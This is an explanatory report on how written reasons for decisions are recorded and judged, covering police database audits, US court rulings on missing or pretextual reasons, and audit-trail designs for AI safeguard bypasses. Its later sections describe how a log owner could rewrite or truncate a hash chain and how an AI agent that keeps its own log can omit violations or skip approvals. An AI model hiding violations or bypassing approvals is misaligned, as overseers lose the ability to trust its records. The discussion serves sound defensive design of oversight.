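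In August 2018 Seda Başay-Yıldız, a lawyer who had represented a family in a trial over neo-Nazi murders, received a threatening fax that included her home address. Somebody had recently looked up her details on a computer at a Frankfurt police station. Investigators used the log to trace the search to an officer's account, but the officer's colleagues could also have used that account. The investigators found no official reason for the search.

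A court later convicted a man from Berlin of sending the threats. Prosecutors believed he got the information by phoning the police and posing as an official. Başay-Yıldız still suspects that an officer was involved.

If the prosecutors are right, the officer who ran the search was honest and had been tricked. If she had been required to give a reason at the time, she would probably have typed something like "call from Berlin police", and investigators could have started with that call.

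Many systems were slow to come under Article 25 because countries could give databases set up before May 2016 until May 2023 to comply, and in exceptional cases until May 2026. Europe also has no equivalent of the American audits, which published the rate of improper searches from year to year. So although the European and American rules can be compared, there are hardly any European results to compare with the American ones.

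### Britain takes the reason out

The UK copied Article 25 into its Data Protection Act 2018 while it was still in the EU. In June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, and section 82 removed the requirement that logs make it possible to establish the justification for a search. Older British systems had also had until May 2023 to comply, so the full duty had applied to them for only about two years.

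The government gave three arguments for the change:

- **Cost.** It estimated that dropping the requirement would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year, worth about £42.8 million.
- **Technical difficulty.** Software can record the time and the account automatically, but an officer usually has to enter the reason by hand.
- **Little value in catching wrongdoers.** An officer who looks up his ex-wife is unlikely to type "looking up my ex-wife", so an investigator would learn little from the entry.

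The estimate of hours depends on how often officers search and how long they take to type. If each entry took 30 seconds, 1.5 million hours would correspond to 180 million entries a year. At that volume the savings look plausible, but it's also hard to see who would have read the entries. The estimate assumes that officers have to type something for each search, which the Directive's preamble doesn't require. Linking each search to a crime number or a case would have taken less time, though it wouldn't cover an officer checking a car at the roadside.

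Critics, including the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, objected that the change would make the police less accountable and the misuse of databases harder to detect. The government is right that an officer who misuses a database will rarely enter the real reason, but a false reason can still be useful. If an officer looks up his ex-wife and enters the number of an unrelated burglary case, an investigator can check it in a few minutes, and the officer can no longer claim to have forgotten why he searched. Some officers also enter the truth, as the one in Texas did about the abortion.

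The government's argument is stronger for large-scale misuse, which can often be detected without recorded reasons. After a serving officer murdered Sarah Everard in 2021, the Metropolitan Police checked who had opened files on the investigation. It identified more than a hundred officers and staff, and suspected that dozens of them had no policing purpose. The check required the names in the log and a list of the people working on the case. The FBI's 70,000 search terms also came to light before anyone had to justify a search in writing.

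British police still have to log the date and time of each consultation and disclosure and, as far as possible, the identity of the person responsible and of anyone who received the data. They must give the logs to the Information Commissioner on request. They also still need a lawful reason to look at the data, but under Section 82 the log no longer has to make it possible to establish that reason. A force may continue to ask for one. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that British law protects police data adequately, so it evidently didn't consider the change a reason to withdraw that finding.

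### When the reason made a difference

The FBI now runs a few thousand searches about Americans a year, and every one has a written reason, an approver and an auditor. In Britain the duty to record a reason applied to an enormous number of routine checks, with no comparable audit. Compulsory reasons seem to have helped the FBI somewhat, but only after the bureau stopped accepting ready-made ones and somebody had to read them. Between 2019 and 2021 the FBI had written reasons but lacked most of the other controls, and its record was poor.

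Written reasons are most useful for single searches by people who are allowed to search. An auditor doesn't need a written reason to be suspicious of a search for 19,000 campaign donors. But if an analyst has looked up one donor, the log entry alone can't show whether she had a tip about him or was just curious. If she wrote a sentence about the tip, the auditor can check it.

No one has tested written reasons properly, by adding or removing them while leaving everything else the same. Section 82 comes close because it removes the reason and keeps the rest of the log. If some British forces stop asking for reasons and others continue, researchers could compare how much misuse each group finds. However, a force that found fewer cases might have better-behaved officers or might have become worse at catching misuse.

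## How do courts treat decisions whose reasons were never written down?

An FBI analyst must now write down a reason before looking up an American's messages, but most people who override an AI system don't have to record why. If the decision leads to a lawsuit, a judge has to work out what the lack of a written reason means. The person may have had no reason, one she would rather not admit, or one she didn't think to write down. Courts have no single rule for telling these apart, and their answer depends on who made the decision and what that person or organisation owed to others.

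### Agencies get one chance

Courts are strictest with US federal agencies. When someone challenges an agency's decision, the court normally judges it on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and the agency's lawyers can't defend it with new ones.

The rule that courts judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave for it comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation into shares in the new company. It based the refusal on what it took to be established legal principles about managers' duties. The Supreme Court thought the commission had misread those principles, and would not uphold the refusal on other grounds the commission could have used but hadn't.

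In the US Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the rule preserved DACA, a programme that protects undocumented immigrants who arrived as children. Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, had ended DACA in 2017 with a short memo that relied mainly on the attorney general's view that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after a lower court had found this explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo with more reasons.

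The Supreme Court voted five to four not to consider most of what Nielsen had added. She could have made a new decision with new reasons, but she chose to defend the old one, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. The court dismissed most of her memo as "post hoc rationalization", the legal term for reasons given after the fact. It then found Duke's memo inadequate, partly because it did not address how much people had come to depend on the programme. Nielsen's memo did discuss that, but too late for the court to consider it.

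Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant to stop lawyers from inventing reasons during a case, whereas Nielsen was running the department. The distinction is fair because the head of a department, unlike its lawyers, can change its policy. But Nielsen wrote her memo while defending a lawsuit, knowing which gaps the lower court had found. The majority thought if agencies could keep adding reasons, the people challenging them would never know what they had to answer.

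In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the transport secretary had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative, and he had not explained why he thought there was none. The Supreme Court didn't require formal written findings, but it rejected the sworn statements officials had prepared for the lawsuit. It sent the case back for a judge to examine the full record, and said the judge might have to question the officials themselves.

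American courts usually avoid questioning officials about their thinking. If an official wrote down findings at the time of the decision, challengers need strong evidence of bad faith before they can question the official, so a written reason offers some protection from having to testify.

Courts would probably take the same approach if an official at a federal benefits office rejected an AI system's recommendation to pay a claim and gave no reason. A court wouldn't uphold the refusal just because the office's lawyers later came up with a good reason. It would probably tell the office to explain the decision or make a new one.

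### When the written reason isn't the real one

Agencies can satisfy the rule by writing down a reason that they didn't act on. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross had taken steps towards adding the citizenship question a week after he started the job, with no concern for voting rights. His staff had then tried to get other agencies to ask for citizenship data before they turned to the voting-rights reason. Chief Justice John Roberts and the court's four liberal justices concluded that the stated reason was a pretext, SCOTUSblog reported.

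The challengers could show this only because they had the department's internal documents. The government first handed over a much thinner official record and later agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. The challengers never questioned Ross, because the Supreme Court had blocked his deposition. If he and his staff had settled everything by phone, the Justice Department's letter might have been the only explanation on file, and Ross would probably have won.

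Losing a case like this needn't stop an agency for long. After the 1943 ruling, the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same decision for different reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. Notice & Comment's *What the DACA Rescission Case Means for Administrative Law* points out that everyone in the DACA case agreed the department could end the programme if it explained itself properly. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won’t Save Us from Trump*, doubted that requiring proper explanations would restrain a determined administration.

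Delay mattered more than Walters expected. The government ran out of time to print census forms with the citizenship question, and Donald Trump left office in 2021 with DACA still in place. But neither result shows that having to give reasons changed anyone's mind.

### Minutes that don't mention safety

Judges trust company directors far more than they trust agencies. They rarely second-guess an honest business decision, even if it turned out badly, so directors seldom need a written reason to defend their decisions.

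Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, is an exception. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders there have been able to sue directors who made no real effort to monitor the company's main legal and safety risks. These claims are very hard to win, and for years judges dismissed nearly all of them at the start.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a shareholder's claims against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder had obtained the minutes of the company's board meetings and used them to sue. Inspectors and auditors had sent managers worrying reports, including positive tests for listeria, but the minutes contained "no evidence" that anyone had told the board, according to Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell Ice Cream Listeria Outbreak and Its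 Fallout* (2019). The minutes also gave no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety.

The court inferred that the board had no system of its own for monitoring the safety of the company's ice cream. Blue Bell argued that its managers ran a food safety programme, that government inspectors visited, and that managers kept the board informed about general operations. The court replied that none of this showed any effort by the board itself. The law firm Skadden (2019) stresses that the judges left directors great freedom to choose how they monitor a company, but required them to "try".

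The inference was provisional because the judges were deciding whether the lawsuit could continue. At that stage, a court assumes that the shareholder's factual claims are true and draws reasonable conclusions in his favour. At a trial, the directors could have testified that they talked about listeria often and that the secretary left it out of the minutes. This happens, since minutes are summaries and company lawyers often advise keeping them short. The case settled for $60 million, so the directors never had to testify.

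In 2021 a Delaware judge drew a similar conclusion about Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its papers showed no regular discussion of the subject before the crashes. The judge let the main claim go ahead, and Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

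In both cases the directors' defence suffered because people expect a board to record in its minutes what it considers important. If a board spends an hour discussing whether its aircraft are safe, somebody should have written that down. Few people would expect any minutes to mention a six-minute phone call about a filter, so a judge could infer much less from the lack of a record in the invented manager's case.

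### What Delaware changed in 2025

Shareholders in both cases had used Section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets them inspect a company's "books and records" before suing. Boeing's shareholders received more than 630,000 pages this way. If a company had few formal records because its directors did business by email, courts could order it to hand over the emails too.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right. Inspection now normally covers a fixed list of documents, which includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received for them, but not ordinary emails. A shareholder who wants anything else must show a compelling need for it and produce clear and convincing evidence that the specific document is essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

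Minutes remain on the list, so another shareholder could still make the argument that worked against Blue Bell. But Delaware judges have also reasoned that a company would have handed over any document that helped it, so a document it didn't produce probably doesn't exist. That reasoning is less convincing when the company was free to withhold its emails, and directors might now say they discussed safety in those emails.

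The change gives companies a reason to keep formal minutes, because a company that has them can usually keep its emails out of an inspection. But it gives them little reason to make those minutes informative. An entry such as "The board discussed the safety of the model" would help defeat the inference, even if the discussion lasted two minutes and the directors ignored a warning.

The change also makes it harder for shareholders to find out about overrides by managers. An inspection would usually not cover an email in which the product lead pressed for the filter to be turned off, unless the email was in the board's papers. Shareholders can still get such emails through ordinary discovery, but only after their lawsuit has passed its first stage without that evidence.

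### A duty to keep records, but not to make them

Once an American company expects a lawsuit, it has to keep existing relevant evidence, including evidence that hurts it. This obligation doesn't require anyone to create new records, such as a memo about a phone call.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic information. A court can act under it only if all of these are true:

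1. The company should have kept the information because it was in a lawsuit or could foresee one.
2. It lost the information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore the information or get it from another source.

If the loss of information harmed the other side, the judge can order a remedy that fits the harm, such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the loss. The most severe penalties include deciding the case against the company or telling the jury to assume that the lost information was unfavourable. The judge can impose these only after finding that the company intended to stop the other side from using the information, and even gross carelessness doesn't meet that standard.

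The hypothetical company deletes chats after 30 days, so the engineer's message of 12 March would disappear on 11 April. If nobody could have foreseen a lawsuit by then, the deletion breaks no rule. If somebody had misused the system at 18:50 and a victim's lawyer had written to the company on 1 April, it would have had ten days to switch off the automatic deletion. The phone call would not affect the company's position under Rule 37(e), because the call was never recorded.

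### Three judges and Google's chats

Google's internal chat service deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless users turned history on. When Google faced lawsuits, it told the relevant employees to keep evidence but left them to decide which chats were relevant and to change the setting themselves, and many didn't change it. Google changed the system in 2023, after years of litigation.

Three federal judges then had to decide what to do about the missing messages, in separate cases that accused Google of abusing its market power.

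| Case | Who weighed the evidence | Response to the missing chats |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games' case about the Play app store, 2023 (Judge James Donato) | A jury | Google paid some legal costs, and the judge told jurors that they could assume the chats would have hurt it |
| The government's case about search, 2024 (Judge Amit Mehta) | The judge | No penalty, but a warning that Google might not be so lucky next time |
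| The government's case about advertising technology, 2025 (Judge Leonie Brinkema) | The judge | No penalty, though she thought Google's conduct might well deserve one |

Google lost at least the main claims in all three cases. Donato held a hearing on the chats and found that Google had intended to keep them out of the litigation, which allowed him to use one of the rule's most severe penalties. He also had to instruct a jury, and jurors who heard nothing about the chats might have taken a sparse record to mean there was nothing to find.

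Mehta and Brinkema were deciding the facts themselves, and each had already seen enough to find against Google. An assumption about what the chats contained would not have changed either ruling, so neither judge needed to settle whether Google had meant to destroy evidence. This approach is efficient, but it's a weak deterrent. Google escaped a penalty for losing evidence because so much other evidence against it had survived. If a company deleted more thoroughly, a judge might be unable to rule against it without the assumption, and would then have to decide what the company had intended.

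Brinkema also criticised Google for misusing privilege, which lets a party withhold legal advice from its opponents. Employees had learned to copy a lawyer into sensitive emails, sometimes without wanting any advice. Google kept these emails, but its opponents could see them only if they persuaded a judge that nobody had wanted the lawyer's advice.

### Two employees in Kraków

Some companies claim that a person reviewed an AI system's output when there is little sign that anyone did. A court then has to decide whether there was any human reasoning to record.

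Uber dismissed several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. European law, like the British rules, gives people extra rights over solely automated decisions, so the drivers wanted to show that their dismissals had been automated. Uber said that staff on a risk team in Kraków examined such cases, and that two of them had to agree before it dismissed anyone. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account.

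In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's dismissals of drivers as automated, concluding that the human part in the decisions was little more than a symbolic act. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications its staff in Kraków had or what they knew about the cases, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The company had to give the drivers information about how the system had reached its results. Uber said it was disappointed and maintained that its processes included meaningful human review.

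The two employees may have looked carefully at every case, and the court didn't find that they had never opened a file or didn't exist. But European law requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. Only Uber could know what its staff had done, and it apparently couldn't supply evidence of it. If the reviewers had written a few lines on each case before the dismissal, recording what they had checked, the result might have been different.

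### 1.2 seconds a claim

Patients suing American health insurers have a harder task, because they generally have to prove that nobody reviewed their claims. The best-known case concerns Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that the company's doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and a doctor then signed off on the mismatches in batches.

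Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has called the reporting biased. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because it applies only after patients have been treated.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that Cigna rejected claims automatically, without the individual review that state law requires. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is central to their argument, because a doctor who kept up that pace over many thousands of claims can't have been reading the files. A long interval before a click would prove little, as with the permission prompts of coding agents.

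But the figure doesn't show whether Cigna broke any rule. Cigna could argue that its doctors exercised their judgement when they decided which diagnoses justified which tests, and that the click merely applied it. That argument isn't absurd for a routine test that is useless without a certain diagnosis. The patients would answer that their insurance entitled them to a doctor's decision about their own case, and that one of them might have had an unusual reason to need the test. A perfect log of every click wouldn't resolve the dispute, because it is partly over what "review" means.

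The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) listed six patients. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna produced a sworn statement from one of its doctors, and the judge accepted that three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung herself, had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients may be unable to tell which process produced a refusal, so even who can sue depends on the insurer's records.

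In the same ruling, in March 2025, the judge held that none of the six had alleged enough to support a claim for denied benefits, but he let them try again and let other parts of the lawsuit proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses would testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. If the patients are right, doctors never formed reasons for rejecting individual claims, so none of those pages will contain any.

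On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Cigna would reply in January 2027 under the dates both sides proposed in August, and the trial is currently set for 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided whether the doctors' clicks counted as review.

### UnitedHealth's promise of a physician

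*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a Minnesota case, also depends on whether people or software made the decisions, but its patients can rely on a written promise. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family's lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation because of nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care he should need. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

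Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth, but two related claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for failure to act in good faith. UnitedHealth told customers in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). If the software made them instead, UnitedHealth may have broken its promise.

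UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery at first to whether nH Predict replaced physicians in the cases of the patients named in the lawsuit. The court refused. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions. She also ordered UnitedHealth to produce its internal AI Review Board's records about the tool, and documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations about care. UnitedHealth did not have to reveal the source code. The court left for later the question of whether nH Predict actually made coverage decisions.

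Those orders are a sensible way to investigate decisions that may have no recorded rationale. A signature on the refusal in Lokken's case would show that a doctor was involved, but not whether she could have disagreed with the prediction. Records of her incentives might show that. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, a doctor had a strong reason not to override the software. UnitedHealth's best answer would be a record of frequent overrides for which nobody was punished.

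The complaint alleges that patients who appealed against these refusals won about 90% of the time. That figure, the lawsuit's most famous, can't be read as the AI system's error rate, because only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed, and they may have had the strongest cases. Posts on social media have nonetheless called it a "90% error rate". According to the newsletter, federal investigators who examined appeals over nursing stays found that private Medicare insurers reversed about 95% of the appealed refusals in general and 97% of those processed by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. Those figures suggest that many refusals were wrong, but we can learn little about the software from the gap between 95% and 97%.

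The plaintiffs' theory of damages largely avoids this problem. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because the price included a human review they didn't get. On that theory, a customer could have lost money even if every refusal was medically correct. On 1 September 2026 Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved.

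At the same hearing she extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other new dates, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Under the court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December to ask for a class action, and the case was to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those two dates may have changed. As with Cigna, the central allegations remain unproven.

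### Who gains from a missing reason?

A missing reason usually hurts the side that has to prove something. The American agencies had to justify their decisions and Uber had to show that its staff did real work, so gaps in their records counted against them. If a victim of the misuse at 18:50 sued the invented company for negligence, the victim would have to prove that the company had been careless. The victim could use the log to show that the filter was off, but the manager could then explain her decision for the first time when she testified, and no equivalent of the *Chenery* rule would stop her.

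Other private decision-makers have the same freedom. An American employer accused of discrimination can wait until after the employee sues to give its reason for the dismissal. If it later changes that reason, the jury can treat the change as a sign that the first one was false. A cautious employer therefore has an incentive to say little until its lawyers know what the evidence will show.

People with something to hide are often better off under these rules if they write less. If the manager mentioned the vice-president's impatience in an email and the company deleted it after receiving a lawyer's letter, a judge might tell the jury that it could assume the email would have hurt the company's case. If she never wrote the email, there would be no deletion to justify that instruction. Meta would be in a stronger position today if its employee had said "Mark decision" aloud instead of typing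 it.

A manager with a good reason is better off writing it down, because a court would find a note written at 18:42 far more convincing than the same claim made two years later. But she has to write it before she knows whether anyone will sue, and most approvals never lead to a lawsuit.

A missing reason is more suspicious when managers with good reasons usually write them down, which is roughly why the gaps in Blue Bell's minutes mattered. In a company where nobody explains approvals, a court can't infer much from one unexplained approval. A company could change this by requiring a sentence of explanation for every safeguard bypass, since a manager who gave no reason would then have to account for the omission. Its lawyers might advise against the policy because, if staff ignored it, an opponent in a lawsuit could quote the rule as well as point to the missing reason.

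## Which records would capture more of the reasoning, and at what cost?

If the invented company overrules its lawyers and requires an explanation for every safeguard bypass, it still has to decide what else to record and how a reviewer will know that nobody has edited the record afterward.

Ojewale and colleagues propose logging decisions as events in their own right, next to the technical entries. They define three kinds:

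- An *approval* authorises something, such as releasing a model.
- A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a standard control, within a set time or scope.
- An *attestation* states that something is so, for instance that a dataset's licence permits its use.

Each entry lists the decision's owner, their rationale, the systems it covers, any conditions, and references to documents such as a risk assessment. A company can also require an approval entry before any release.

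Ojewale and colleagues have built a working prototype, a small open-source Python library, but report no field trial. Nobody has shown that approvers would fill in the rationale any better than the doctors in Riyadh did. Ojewale and colleagues suggest experiments to test whether such a trail changes how people behave.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

The library protects its entries with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The library uses a standard function called SHA-256. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, uses the same method for a system that helps institutions make decisions, and his formula amounts to this:

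```
h(0) = a fixed starting value
h(i) = SHA-256( h(i-1) followed by the text of entry i )
```

Each fingerprint therefore depends on the entry and everything before it. SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the number of letters in the entry, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
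|---|---|---|
| Filter off for one hour | 3 × 0 + 19 = 19 | 19 |
| Filter back on | 3 × 19 + 12 = 69 | 69 |
| Launch approved | 3 × 69 + 14 = 221 | 21 |

Now suppose somebody changes "one hour" to "one month". The entry has 20 letters, so its fingerprint should be 20, but the log still has 19. If he corrects that, "Filter back on" should have 72 and not 69. He has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the final one comes out as 30. An auditor who wrote down 21 the night before will notice. (The toy version would miss a change to "one week", which has the same number of letters. SHA-256 would catch it.)

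Without the auditor's note, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain and leave no mismatch. He can also delete "Launch approved", since 19 and 69 still agree with each other. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, includes a chain with this weakness, and its check accepts even an empty log. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but that is true only if someone outside the company holds the latest fingerprint. They list outside timestamping services as optional. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) writes that publishing each fingerprint immediately fixes its date more precisely than publishing in batches, but costs more and reveals more about the company's activity.

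A chain also can't show that an entry was never made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an AI agent writes its own log and often records its own approvals, so it can omit a violation without leaving a trace in the log. The remedy is a record that someone else keeps, such as the log of a gateway that every relevant action must pass through.

Brömme suggests measuring missing records by dividing the number of expected records that exist by the number expected. If the settings log shows that the filter was switched off 12 times in March and nine of those have a decision record, coverage is 75%. The count of 12 has to come from a source other than the decision records, because otherwise a missing record would be left out of both numbers. This works for filter changes but not for phone calls, because no list exists of the calls a company should expect.

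Finally, the chain preserves false reasons as well as true ones. According to Brömme, a fingerprinted and published approval doesn't establish that the approver understood the consequences or "that no other unrecorded discussion occurred". Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation", so the bank in their hypothetical example would still have to interview its staff.

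### What the approver had in front of her

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that stores a snapshot of what the reviewer saw before an AI system takes an irreversible action, along with the reviewer's identity, her decision and the version of the policy in force. A separate component holds the password for the action and carries it out only if it matches the stored approval. This prevents anyone from approving one version of a change and releasing another. It also prevents an AI agent from skipping the approval, provided the agent has no other way to get the password.

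The paper reports a test of the design on 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the finished work, the fingerprint of the reconstructed version matched the recorded one. The paper doesn't compare the design with an approval system in live use, and it states that replaying a record "cannot recover evidence shown outside the snapshot", such as what a manager heard in a phone call. A snapshot can also include a risk assessment that the manager never read.

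Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, try to record what the reviewer did with the evidence. AI agents write arguments for and against each option, citing sources, and the reviewer can accept, reject, change or add to them. After each action, the software recalculates the scores and logs the action, keeping any rejected arguments in the record. The software also maps the arguments, which would spare people the labour that made earlier argument-mapping tools fail.

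It also lets the software frame the decision, and no agent is likely to mention the vice-president's impatience as a reason. In the example code, each agent scores the strength of its own arguments. After the reviewer finishes, the software selects the option with the highest score and writes the explanation, which may not be the reason she would have given. Akhtar works for the database company MongoDB and Freeman for Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. Their examples are about labelling sensors and the causes of warranty claims, and the scores in the warranty example are illustrative.

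### The filter with a fuller record

Here is how the manager's approval might look with the fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose, plus a snapshot:

```
type         risk waiver
time         2026-03-12 18:42:15
owner        manager_052
rationale    Engineer needs the filter off for a test. No customer
             can reach chat-eu-1 this evening.
scope        misuse_filter on chat-eu-1
condition    Back on by 20:00
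references   Request of 18:31; risk assessment, version 3
shown        Both documents; list of accounts that can reach chat-eu-1
policy       Filter changes, version 7
previous     5d0c...
fingerprint  e91a...
```

The access log left six questions open. This record answers one of them fully.

| Question | What the record adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The engineer's stated purpose | Whether the test was her own idea |
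| Who pressed for it? | Nothing | The product lead |
| What evidence did the manager see? | The documents on her screen | What she heard on the phone |
| Who objected? | Nothing | The colleague at lunch |
| Which alternatives did they consider? | Nothing | The isolated copy, or a change for one account |
| When should the bypass end? | 20:00 | Nothing |

In the version of the call where she gave in, the manager could type the same rationale. But a reviewer could check its claim about customers, and the snapshot wouldn't include the list of accounts if she had never opened it. So the record could show that she hadn't looked at the evidence on file, but not that she was worried about the launch.

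Snapshots also have a drawback, because they copy confidential documents into a log designed so that nothing can be deleted. A company can reduce the problem by storing only a fingerprint of each document in the log and keeping the document itself elsewhere, under separate deletion rules. But a reviewer may later find the fingerprint of a risk assessment that no longer exists.

### Declaring the phone call

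When a US federal agency decides a case through a formal hearing, 5 U.S.C. 557(d) bars interested outsiders from privately discussing the merits with the officials involved. An official who receives such a communication must put it on the public record, with a memo of anything said aloud. The rule doesn't cover simple enquiries about the status of the case.

In 1981 the Federal Labor Relations Authority was deciding whether to strip the striking air traffic controllers' union of its legal status. Another union's leader raised the case over dinner with one of the authority's members. An appeals court had to order a special hearing to find out what they had said, when a memo written the next morning would have taken less work. The court disapproved of the conversation but let the decision stand because it concluded that the dinner hadn't affected the outcome.

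The company could borrow the memo without the ban, by adding one field:

```
contacts     18:36, product lead, by phone. Wants the filter off
             tonight because the launch is tomorrow.
```

This field would fill the largest gap in the record. However, the product lead is a colleague, and colleagues are supposed to talk to each other. A manager who had to declare every conversation about her work would have little time for anything else. The field should therefore apply only to safeguard bypasses, and only to people who urged a particular answer.

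She could also leave the call out. Requiring the product lead to file his own brief entry would help, because they would then both have to agree to omit it. The phone system's record of a six-minute call would also help, for as long as that record is kept. But a determined product lead could still make his case at lunch, before anyone has filed a request.

The field should cover software as well. If the manager asked a chatbot whether the test was safe, she could attach the conversation. When an AI agent makes the request, the record can include its messages in full. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) also proposes giving each delegated task an identifier that leads back to the original instruction. That helps establish who made the request when one agent has passed the task to another, but it doesn't identify anyone who persuaded that person to give the instruction.

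### Objections and the people who make them

Brömme's decision record has fields for the arguments, the dissenting views and the participants' uncertainty. He would also log refusals, which would expose an engineer who kept asking managers until the third agreed.

The person who objects should write or confirm the entry. If somebody else does it, people may later dispute what the objector did, as happened at OpenAI over whether Holden Karnofsky had voted against or abstained. But signing an objection can hurt a person's career. The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, through which diplomats can challenge a policy and expect a reply, and its rules forbid retaliation. When about a thousand of them used it in 2017 to oppose a travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

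Aviation has better evidence that protection makes people more candid. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust the body that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes the names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting such reports, and its air traffic controllers went from filing about 15 a year to 980 in the first year of the scheme. The law also made it an offence not to report an incident, so protection alone can't explain the increase.

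The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. American hospitals have had legal protection for certain safety reports since 2005, but the health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had picked up only about 14% of cases in which patients were harmed. Fear isn't the only reason people keep quiet, as staff often hadn't realised that an event was the kind they should report.

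The company could protect the manager's colleague by removing his name before sending his objection to the safety committee, and by promising not to punish anyone for raising a concern that turns out to be unfounded. But it can't promise to keep the objection from a court, because a company policy doesn't create a legal privilege. A written warning that the manager ignored would be very useful to a victim's lawyer.

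### A second approver who missed the call

A second approver adds little if the product lead phones both approvers, or if the second approver sees that the manager has already agreed. The company could send her the same documents, hide the manager's answer until she has written her own, and make her declare any contacts too.

Hospitals have found this kind of independence hard to maintain. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 3,500 doses of medicine that two people had to check. The second nurse checked independently in only 1% of cases. In over 90%, the first nurse had told the second nurse something that could influence the check.

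*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, supports several rules for group approval, including unanimity, a quorum and a weighted vote with a veto. These rules determine how votes are counted but don't keep voters from influencing each other. The draft also has no defence against "a human who approves without reading the artefact", and adding a second approver who doesn't read it either adds little protection.

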